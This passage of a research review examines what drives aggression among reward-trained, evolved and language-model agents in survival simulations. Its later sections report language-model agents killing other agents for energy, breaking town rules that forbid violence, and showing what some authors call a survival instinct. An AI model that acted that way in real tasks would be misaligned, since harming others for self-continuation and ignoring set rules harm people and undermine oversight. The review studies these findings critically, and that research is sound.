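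If both are full, small maps have a quarter as many agents as large ones, at 16 times the density. They may not have been full. Earlier versions of Neural MMO add one agent per step. If the 2021 version did too, a population whose members live for 52 steps has only about 52 members at a time, whatever the cap. Even then, each policy had fewer living companions on the small maps. There was therefore more killing where there were fewer agents, so a larger population can't be the cause. The cause could still be crowding or the amount of food per agent, since a smaller map also has less forest for each agent.

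Training may also matter, since the policy trained on large maps killed faster than the other policy in both settings. This is weak evidence because training on large maps was unstable and the study reports no repeated runs for these figures.

### Competitions and later versions

The rewards in later competitions make the results harder to use as evidence about fighting. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with 128 agents in 16 teams of eight. A team earned 10 points for surviving the longest, 6 for second place and so on down to nothing, plus half a point for each opponent it killed. After 240 steps, a damaging fog began to close in from the edges, which forced the survivors together.

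Most entrants avoided fights because they reasoned that survival was worth more than kills. On average, a team could land at most eight killing blows, worth 4 points. Yet realikun's policy, the most aggressive of the top three, won every track. Liu and colleagues suggest that cautious teams were at a disadvantage once the fog forced them to fight, which let an aggressive team become much stronger than the rest. But passerby, another leading entrant, fought more than its cautious rival doublez, took more damage and survived less well. In the hawk–dove game, a fighter does best when most of its opponents hold back. If the same holds here, realikun's policy might have done worse in a field of imitators.

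In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed goal of survival with a system of tasks that users can define, such as collecting items or defeating opponents. They blamed the broad survival goal for encouraging dominant strategies that left many of the game's features unused. Survival still mattered a great deal in the next competition. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers ranked 86 entries by average lifespan and by tasks completed, and that the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91.

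One of the two winning policies completed 17 per cent of its tasks when it controlled all 128 agents, and 25 per cent when it shared the world with other entrants' policies. It did worse in the first case because its own copies were tougher competition. Both winners had trained with extra rewards that an agent could earn by causing damage, so their agents' aggression was not purely a by-product of pursuing the tasks.

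*PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes Neural MMO 3, which supports hundreds to thousands of agents and still includes foraging and combat. One training run covered 640 billion steps, or roughly 12,000 years of play, in a little over three days on six graphics cards. At that speed, researchers could train many populations at each combination of agent count, map size and food supply, and count the attacks.

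### When foragers gather instead of spreading out

Agents in Neural MMO can see nearby food, so they learn little from watching a rival, which may eat the food they are heading for. The incentive changes when agents can't see the food. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, trained 25 or 50 agents to search a square of 50 by 50 units for hidden targets. Each agent has its own policy and gets 1 point for each target it finds. At each step it moves one unit, straight on or in a random new direction. It sees only whether other agents are within a narrow cone ahead, and whether any of them has just found a target. Agents can't attack each other and get no reward for staying near others.

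Agents that could see only a short way searched as if they were blind. Those that could see beyond a certain range used a different strategy. They turned constantly, staying in roughly the same area, until they saw a successful agent, and then went straight towards it. They found more food this way, and they formed clusters. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues measured clustering by dividing the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the distance expected if agents were scattered at random, so a ratio below 1 means that agents are clustered. When vision was just short of the range at which the strategy changed, the ratio was above 1, because agents tended to turn when they saw an unsuccessful neighbour and so spread out, like those in Neural MMO.

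The range of vision at which clustering began depended on the food:

- **Who loses a target after someone takes it.** In one version, a target became unavailable only to the agent that had collected it, so others could follow and collect it too. Clustering then began at a shorter range than in the version where the target disappeared for everyone.
- **How long a target stays empty.** If it disappears for everyone for 4 steps, an agent that sees a success 3 units away will arrive too early, but one that sees it 6 units away will find the target restored. Longer depletion therefore requires longer sight.
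- **How many targets there are.** With 100 targets, an agent moving in a straight line finds one about every 25 steps, by the study's approximation. With 200 it would take about 12, so following others has less to offer and clustering starts only at a longer range.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues also enlarged the world and the population together, keeping density constant. The switch did not become sharper as the number of agents grew. Here too, food supply conditions and what agents could see had a clearer effect than population size.

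These agents gathered most readily when taking food left it available to others. When taking food removed it for everyone, they kept apart unless they could see far enough that the food had returned by the time they arrived. If they could attack, gathering would put more victims within reach, but they would have least reason to fight over food in the conditions where they gathered most readily.

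## Evolved populations: separating the number of agents from crowding

Suarez and colleagues counted kills on maps of different sizes, but density and food per agent could vary along with the number of agents. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues kept density constant, but their agents could not attack. Another experiment, in which agents evolved instead of learning from reward, kept density constant and allowed attacks. Its populations ranged from about 1,100 to 63,000 agents, and agents that could see attacked at nearly the same rate across that range.

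### Change without a reward

Like the organisms in PolyWorld, the agents in these studies have no reward to increase. Each agent has its own network, which stays the same for life. An agent that gathers enough resources produces a child with a copy of its network, with small random changes called mutations. An agent dies if it finds too few resources.

A behaviour spreads if it helps its carriers to leave more surviving children. Suppose that agents with a certain mutation leave 1 + *s* surviving children for every one that the others leave, and that they make up a share *x* of the population. After one generation their share is

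$$x' = \frac{x(1+s)}{1+sx}$$

With *s* = 0.05, a mutation carried by 1 agent in 1,000 takes about 142 generations to reach half the population, and chance may eliminate it while few agents carry it. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, can start attacking as soon as its estimates favour attack by a tiny margin.

In evolved populations, the number of agents is an outcome of the simulation, as it was for Yang, Yu and colleagues' predators. PolyWorld worked this way whenever its population could sustain itself, though *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) reports a cap of 300 agents. Populations of learning agents can also change size. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, a population grows when its agents' returns improve.

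### Foragers that could reproduce

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier evolved foragers in an extended version of the commons game. The grid has 200 by 400 cells, holds up to 1,000 agents, and does not reset during a run of a million steps. Unlike in the original game, food has a small chance of growing even where there is no other food nearby.

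An agent starts with 3 units of energy, burns 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each piece of food, so it must eat once every 40 steps to break even. It has a child after keeping its energy above a threshold for 140 steps. It dies after 200 steps below the threshold, or of old age. An agent that stays fed can therefore survive and reproduce without eating more than its rivals. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) uses a similar rule.

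At the published settings, about four pieces of food appear at random across the map each step, enough to feed roughly 160 agents even if they have eaten all the other food. Yet the population collapsed in three of the five runs. In one of the two runs where it survived, agents that travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across coexisted with agents that stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread.

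Hamon and colleagues then moved 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small test worlds where food did not regrow. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the researchers allowed reproduction, new agents began to appear after 20 steps, and the average agent ate significantly more. The group later slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

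The births increased the number of agents and their density, and reduced the food per agent. Any of these three changes could have made the agents greedier. The newcomers were also relatives, and Hamon and colleagues raise the possibility that parents eat less for the sake of their children. These agents cannot attack, so the result concerns greed and not aggression, but it suggests that researchers running a short test can mistake a brief reaction to newcomers for a lasting one.

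### A world where a dead rival leaves food

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, by Joseph Bejjani and colleagues (2025), describes much larger evolved populations whose members can kill. Agents need water, energy and biomass, which is the material of their bodies. Every action uses a little water and energy. The water returns to the landscape, while new energy grows slowly on biomass lying free on the ground. Each agent needs a fixed amount of biomass to exist and must collect extra to have a child. The total amount of biomass never changes, so every living agent holds material that another could use for its offspring.

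An attack kills all the agents in the 3-by-3 square directly in front of the attacker. Whatever a victim was carrying drops onto its cell, where any agent can eat it. Killing can feed the killer, as in PolyWorld and Neural MMO, but only if the killer gets to the dropped food first. The designers neither reward attacks nor program agents to make them.

Each agent has a small network without memory. The agent senses its own body, the resources in its cell and the direction it faces. Some agents also see a 7-by-7 patch of the world around them, including the colours of other agents. Children inherit their parent's colour with small changes, so sighted agents could in principle tell families apart. Agents can take nine actions: rest, step forward, turn left, turn right, attack, reproduce, and eat each of the three resources. An agent that chose uniformly at random would attack on 11 per cent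 of steps.

Bejjani and colleagues ran each setting four times from different random starts. Most runs lasted 2 million steps, but the largest runs with sighted agents stopped at 1.7 million. Small rounding differences on graphics processors grow over time, so even runs with the same random seed can turn out differently.

### From 1,100 agents to 63,000

In their attack experiments, Bejjani and colleagues used four sizes of a terrain called Ocean. Each world started with one agent per 32 cells and the same density of biomass. The table shows the results for sighted agents. Its densities and last row are calculated from the published averages.

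| World (cells) | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average population | 1,092 | 4,213 | 16,345 | 63,198 |
| Agents per cell | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Attacks, as a share of actions | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Kills per 100 steps of life | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

(For the 256-by-256 world, the paper gives an average of 0.76 kills per attack, but its four runs average 0.77.)

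The population grows 58-fold across the table, while density falls by only 10 per cent. Biomass increases in proportion to world size, so the amount per agent also stays nearly constant. The comparison therefore nearly isolates the effect of population size. If the share of actions that were attacks had risen in proportion to the number of agents, it would have reached about 64 per cent in the largest world.

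The attack rate rises by about a third, mostly between the two smallest worlds. The rise is probably not due to chance, because every run at 256 by 256 and 512 by 512 had a higher attack rate than every run at 128 by 128. Edges may be part of the reason. An agent at an edge has fewer neighbours, and about 9 per cent of cells in the smallest world lie within three cells of an edge, compared with about 1 per cent in the largest. One of the four runs in the largest world had fewer agents and more movement than the others, and an attack rate of only 1.1 per cent.

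Agents still kill each other often, despite these low percentages. In the largest world, they kill roughly 680 others at every step. If attacks were the only cause of death, the average agent would live for about 90 to 120 steps. The kill rate is slightly below the 1.2 to 2.9 kills per 100 steps in Neural MMO, although the rules differ.

### Accuracy compared with chance

Bejjani and colleagues describe the sighted agents as killing successfully about 75 per cent of the time. But the measure counts victims, and one attack can kill several. If the agents were spread at random, an attack in a random direction would kill 0.60 agents on average in the smallest world and 0.54 in the largest, which is the average number of agents in a square of nine cells.

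The sighted agents therefore kill only about a third more per attack than chance would predict. The ratio is 1.30 in the smallest world and 1.35 in the largest, so the small fall in kills per attack reflects lower density, not worse aim. If the agents keep apart, a random attack would find fewer victims, so their aim may be better than these ratios suggest. The researchers saw almost no clusters of sighted agents and think they may have evolved to avoid one another.

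### Agents that could not see

Populations without vision gave a very different result. The first column below leaves out one of the four runs.

| World (cells) | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average population | 869 | 2,473 | 7,323 | 22,788 |
| Agents per cell | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Attacks, as a share of actions | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
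| Kills per attack | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Kills per attack expected by chance | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The population in the omitted run died out. Its attack rate averaged 56 per cent, which Bejjani and colleagues attribute to the dwindling population. When only a few agents remain, one that attacks constantly can greatly raise the average for a step. The smallest world appears to be the most violent of the four when this run is included, with an attack rate of 14.9 per cent, but its rate is otherwise the same as for sighted agents.

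Among the blind agents, larger populations attacked about six times as often, but their density also fell by more than half, so population size may not be the only cause. The lower density explains part of the fall in accuracy, because fewer victims were within reach. Clustering probably explains much of the rest. Blind agents often gathered in corners, which take up a larger share of a small world, and a single attack there can kill several agents. In one of the 256-by-256 runs, the average attack killed more than one agent.

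Bejjani and colleagues say that confounding factors make it hard to tell why the blind agents had high kill rates. In the largest world, blind agents killed only slightly more per attack than chance would predict, so they may have been attacking almost indiscriminately. Runs under the same conditions also varied widely, with attack rates ranging from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent at 256 by 256.

Vision made more difference than the number of agents did. In the 512-by-512 world, the sighted population was more than twice as large and dense as the blind one but attacked a third as often. In a further test on that map, agents with a 3-by-3 view behaved much like blind ones, while a 9-by-9 view brought no clear improvement over 7 by 7. This may be because attacks reach three cells ahead, which is as far as an agent can see from the centre of a 7-by-7 view. With a 3-by-3 view, it sees only one cell ahead.

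### Weaker attacks and larger populations

A full attack takes 10 health points, the most an agent can have. Bejjani and colleagues reduced the damage to 5 and then 2.5 points in the 256-by-256 Ocean world, and found that weaker attacks became rarer.

The populations also grew, so more agents lived closer together on the same map, with less biomass for each, but they still attacked less. The lower value of an attack outweighed any effect that numbers, crowding and scarcity may have had. When a kill takes several hits, the attacker spends more time on it and the victim has a chance to move away, so agents that forage instead leave more children.

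Children start with 5 health points, so even the half-strength attack could kill a newborn in one hit. In another experiment, the researchers started children with 1 point and halved the healing rate for all agents. Agents then attacked less often and moved slightly more, and the population was slightly smaller. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that weak newborns must concentrate on finding food. A full-strength attack kills any agent, so the change did not make victims easier to kill.

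### Why the starting number hardly mattered

Starting with more agents is an unreliable way to test the effect of population size, because the difference may not last. Bejjani and colleagues varied the starting population from 128 to 8,192 in Beach, a 256-by-256 world where agents could not attack. Within 50,000 steps, all the populations had reached similar sizes. Small populations grew until they had used the available resources, and large ones shrank. The world has a carrying capacity, though it is not set by an explicit rule.

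The highest population that each run reached averaged 3,178 for those that started with 128 agents and 4,026 for those that started with 8,192. The small advantage of the larger start came from the biomass in the extra agents' bodies, which remained in the world after they died. Changing the food supply had a much larger effect:

| Share of cells with biomass at the start | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
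|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest population, on average | 1,608 | 2,466 | 3,786 | 5,353 |

These averages exclude runs that died out. Eight times as much biomass supported only 3.3 times as many agents at the peak, so the supply per agent also rose. In a world like this, adding food changes population size, density and food per agent together. Separating density from food per agent would require an outside control on population size, such as PolyWorld's cap.

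### One large world or many small ones

Beach also tested whether a large world only averages out the chance events of many small ones. Its agents need water, but many wander onto land and die there, gradually moving biomass out of the water. A population can recover if some agents evolve to fetch biomass from the land and return. The test used three sets of runs with the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. With a compass, agents evolved to do this in all four runs at 512 by 512 and in 15 of 16 at 256 by 256. In the 64 runs at 128 by 128, the behaviour was unreliable and many populations died out.

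Sixteen separate small worlds would together outlast a typical small world even if size had no other effect, because they die out only if all sixteen populations do. Bejjani and colleagues do not account for this when they argue that the success rates would have been similar if a large world were just many small ones side by side.

Survival times without a compass are better evidence that size matters. Four populations at 128 by 128 lasted between 55,000 and 90,000 steps, while four at 512 by 512 lasted between 280,000 and 1,085,000. A set of small worlds survives as long as its longest-lived member, but even that one would probably die out much sooner than most of the large worlds. The wider sea may also have helped, because agents in the middle of it are farther from land. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, said in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that a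 larger population is less likely to get "wiped out by something pathological early on".

All of this concerns foraging without attack. Simple averaging fits the results for aggression among sighted agents in Ocean fairly well, since many small worlds side by side would also have about the same attack rate as a single small world.

### Population size as a cause of aggression

The nearly constant attack rate of the sighted populations fits the prediction from the hawk–dove game. This result also makes it less likely that numbers alone caused the extra deaths among Khan and colleagues' 630 agents. Food per agent, and probably density, also changed in that case. However, the smallest evolved population had about 1,100 members, so the experiment did not test an increase from 2 agents to 12, or from 230 to 630.

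The comparison also does not test crowding or scarcity, because both stayed nearly constant. A researcher could study scarcity by varying the initial biomass in Ocean with attacks allowed, then counting attacks per encounter as the population adjusted to the new supply. Bejjani and colleagues varied initial biomass in Beach, but without attacks.

### Why evolved agents are only indirect evidence about learning ones

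An agent that learns from its own reward has no reason to spare a relative, but evolution can favour sparing relatives because they tend to carry the same inherited behaviour. In Bejjani and colleagues' world, a child appears directly behind its parent, outside the area that the parent's next attack would hit. Because children appear so close to their parents, neighbours are often related. Evolution may therefore have reduced attacks on neighbours in a way that selfish learning would not. The effect is uncertain because relatives who live close together also compete for the same food. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* (2016) notes that such competition can reduce or cancel the benefit of helping relatives.

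Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents a reward that copies this feature of evolution. At each step, agent *i* receives

$$r_i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(i,j)$$

where *k*(*i*, *j*) is the share of genes that agents *i* and *j* have in common. Killing an agent with identical genes reduces the killer's reward by 1 for every step that the victim would have lived. Killing an unrelated agent has no such cost, and the killer also takes half of the victim's stored food.

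The agents in Abrantes and colleagues' study started as five founders with different genes. They first learned to attack everyone they met. As they became better at gathering food, they had more children and met relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. It then fell quickly as the agents learned to recognise and spare relatives while still attacking others. Later, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. With a purely individual reward, the same learning method would give agents no reason to spare relatives or to let relatives eat them.

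The way agents adapt can also change how many of them a world supports. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) compared agents that only evolve with agents that also learn during life, on a 100-by-100 grid. With one network design, the populations that only evolved averaged 6,008 agents, which lived for about 29 steps. The two kinds that also learned averaged 5,071 and 4,905 agents, which lived for 67 and 63 steps. Each kind had three runs. The paper does not report attack rates, and in its world an inherited number, not the network, determines whether an agent attacks a neighbour of another species.

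Evolved agents without memory also cannot change their policy during life. If attacking stops being worthwhile, a learner can give it up after some bad experiences, whereas an evolved population changes only as its members die and others reproduce. Some simulations combine evolution with learning. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents inherit how rewarding they find food and other experiences, then learn from those rewards by PPO. The same comparison at constant density could include such agents, with and without learning. According to John, Walsman's team is now working on even larger worlds that run across several graphics processors.

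## Language models as the agents in survival worlds

Since 2024, researchers have also put large language models into worlds with scarce food. Developers train these neural networks on a vast body of human writing to continue a text, then train them further to follow instructions. At each step, the model reads a description of the agent's surroundings and replies with an action. Its network normally stays the same during a run, and it gets no reward for eating or killing. It can adjust only by reading notes on earlier steps. Its behaviour therefore depends on its earlier training and on the wording of its instructions, called the prompt.

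Later studies follow the pattern of two simulations from 2024. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti and colleagues, groups of agents shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others could not reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. Better reasoning may not be enough, since the strongest of the newer models that Guo and colleagues tested wrote about the dilemma in its notes and still used up the apples. In the second simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* by Dai and colleagues, agents could rob one another. *The Energy Society* reports that the pressure to survive there led to more cooperative social structures.

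### A Sugarscape for language models

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used language models to control the agents in a world like Sugarscape, where agents had followed fixed rules. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and die when their energy runs out.

| Action | Change in energy |
|---|---|
| Moving one cell | −2 |
| Staying put | −1 |
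| Sending a message | −1 |
| Reaching an energy source | +50 |
| Reproducing | −150 |
| Sharing | Loses the amount it gives |
| Killing another agent | Gains the victim's energy |

One attack kills, and the rules list no loss to the attacker. The prompt sets no goal, but it states that agents die without energy and can kill others to get more. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 grid of cells and keeps notes from its last three steps.

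In the first population test, agents running on GPT-4o-mini could reproduce but could not share or attack. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps. In later runs of 1,000 steps, agents could also share and attack, but they could reproduce only while the population was below 60. GPT-4o agents shared a great deal and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce, rarely shared and never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami plot these rates over time but give no averages.

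The published percentages come from a much smaller test, in which two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared. The prompt in the "game" version had one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
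|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but the published percentages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, so 83 per cent probably means five out of six. The widely quoted attack rate of over 80 per cent therefore comes from one model in a handful of two-agent trials. It also can't be used to measure how much scarcity increased attacks, because the runs with plentiful food had up to 60 agents and different starting conditions.

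### Incentives, stories or the prompt?

In the two-agent test, an agent that stays still lives for 20 steps. If it kills the other agent at the start, it has enough energy for 40. Sharing only moves energy from one agent to the other. All eight models faced these same payoffs, but five never attacked, so incentives alone can't explain why some models attacked and others didn't.

The rules also make killing worthwhile when food is plentiful. Masumori and Ikegami print the full record of one step for an agent that held 343 units of energy, as much as seven energy sources provide. An agent that killed it would have gained all its energy. It had four others in view, and chose to stay put and attack none of them. A program trained to collect as much energy as possible would probably have learned to hunt in this world.

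Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. If each model had a single general drive to survive, the ones that attack should also avoid other dangers. A further experiment partly tests this. It instructed agents to fetch a treasure, either by a safe path or through deadly poison:

| Model | Attacked when starving | Followed the instruction through poison |
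|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 33% |

GPT-4o's behavior fits the idea of a survival drive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy and then walked into poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku did neither. The models may instead have learned separate habits about violence, generosity and obedience. These habits could still come from human stories, since none of the experiments varied the models' training text. Testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in their training text.

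Adding the "game" sentence was a more direct test of the prompt's effect because it left every rule unchanged. If each condition had six trials, GPT-4o attacked in five without the sentence and in one with it. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so confirming the effect would take more trials. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that GPT-4o continues a story about a game differently from a story about starvation.

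### Ten agents, four models

Newer models also differ widely under identical rules. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. Agents needed energy to stay alive. They could punch one another, steal and burn buildings, although the rules they read prohibited all three. In four of the towns, every agent ran on the same model, and the fifth town mixed the models. The table shows these three offences as a share of all actions:

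| Model | Alone | In the mixed town | Survivors when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |

The Gemini agents kept fighting and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents were mostly peaceful and all died. The Grok agents' rate of violence was ten times lower in the mixed town, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the calmer agents around them. However, only three agents in that town ran on Grok, and the figures come from one representative run per town. Agents running on the same model also differed, and the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent. Akkil and colleagues did not vary the number of agents.

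### Raising the cost of living

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity while keeping the model and the starting population fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled 16 agents on a 9-by-9 grid, where eight sites produced 24 units of food per turn in total. Each agent burned a set amount per turn, so dividing 24 by that amount gives the number of agents that the food could sustain:

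| Food burned per agent per turn | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents the food could sustain | 12 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Attacks | 76 and 85 | 63 | 61 | 39 | 19 |
| Completed trades | 11 and 12 | 12 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| Length of game in turns | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 20 |

The number of attacks fell steeply as food got scarcer, mostly because the agents died sooner. Attacks made up about 12 to 13 per cent of actions at the lowest cost of living and 9 per cent at the highest, so scarcity did not make these agents more violent. Each setting had one run, except the lowest, which had two, so the peak in trades could be due to chance.

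### Changing the goal and changing the food

Two experiments varied both the wording and the scarcity. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents fish from a shared lake, and each needs seven fish per round. They write laws as short programs and vote on them, and a law can expel a member. In the richest version, the lake can supply 50 fish per round, more than the 35 the agents need. In the poorest, it ends up supplying 28, enough for only four agents.

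Rehm then took one law that expels a named agent and asked eight models to vote on it under different conditions. With no extra wording, agents accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when fish were plentiful, 8 per cent when supplies were tight and 34 per cent when there were too few for everyone. Adding a note to the prompt had a larger effect than scarcity. When there were too few fish, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The notes had a large effect only where removing someone would help the rest. When fish were plentiful, approval varied by no more than 9 points between them.

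Expelling another agent is closer to aggression. Across all levels of scarcity, the self-interest note raised approval of expulsion by 13 points. How the law was presented made a larger difference. In a separate test, approval was 8 per cent when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named no one. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not missed it.

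*The Energy Society* compared two stated goals, maximising one's own energy and maximising the group's. Its five agents run on small models and use energy whenever they produce text. With the selfish goal, no agent in the main experiment gave energy away. With the group goal, donations made up 29 per cent of one agent's actions, mostly to revive others that had run out, and between 0 and 13 per cent of the other four agents' actions. When the designers had all models use the same small amount of energy to produce text, no agent ran out and donations stopped under both goals. Here too, the wording of the goal changed behaviour only when other agents needed energy.

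The selfish goal led to little sabotage. In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to whoever attempted it, and agents did this four times in all. However, destroying a job brings the saboteur no energy, whereas a killer in Masumori and Ikegami's world takes everything its victim has.

What agents know about one another can also change how much they fight. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents build industry and weapons while drawing on a shared biosphere, and an attack succeeds only against a neighbour with fewer weapons. Agents that could see their neighbours' status attacked more, yet more of the biosphere survived. The same combination appeared in the commons game.

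### Groups of 4 to 256

Few studies with language models vary the population size, partly because every decision requires a call to the model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided a call for every decision by having each model write strategies in advance as computer programs. Half the strategies followed a selfish instruction and half a collective one. The programs shared a resource in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The researchers scaled the stock with group size, so the resource per agent stayed constant, and agents could not crowd each other because there was no map.

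In each round, an agent takes either a restrained share or twice as much. If *S* is the stock left after the harvest and *k* its maximum, the next stock is

$$S + 2S\left(1 - \frac{S}{k}\right)$$

up to the limit *k*. When everyone holds back, half of a full stock remains and it recovers completely. If one agent in a group of four takes double, the next stock is 16 per cent smaller. In a group of 64, it is 0.8 per cent smaller. The greedy agent doubles its catch either way, but it feels the damage much less in the larger group.

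Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who copied the models and instructions of more successful users. In groups of four, the users reached 91 per cent on a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (100). In groups of 64, they reached 15 per cent, and selfish instructions dominated. Group size also mattered in the fishery with learning agents, but in this experiment the instructions could offset its effect. Groups consisting only of collective programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's collective programs reached only about 50 per cent in groups of 64. The programs could not attack one another, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about fighting.

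Population size mattered less in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. With 7, 11 or 15 agents, the more sophisticated populations overtook the simple ones once the shared resource had room for about half the agents.

### What carries over to agents trained by reward

The agents in Gathering learned to shoot because it brought them more apples. They were not trained on text, so a sentence about games, duty or death could not have affected them. Findings about prompt wording and about differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT models therefore don't apply to such agents. Findings about payoffs still apply, because a reward-trained agent that explores enough will tend to discover when attacking brings more reward.

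Language models can also learn from reward, and their initial habits may then disappear. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models in three two-player games, each model on its own reward. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the choices relabelled A and B, so that the models were less likely to recognise it. In the other two, players divided items that they valued differently. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their rewards fell to the level that greedy players get.

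A different training method, which also accounts for how the other player's rewards respond, produced agents that cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. These games have no food, deaths or crowds, but they suggest that a language model's peaceful behaviour before training on selfish rewards is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Researchers could test this directly in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent world by rewarding all eight models for each step they stayed alive. If all of them learned to attack, the payoffs would have overridden the models' initial differences.
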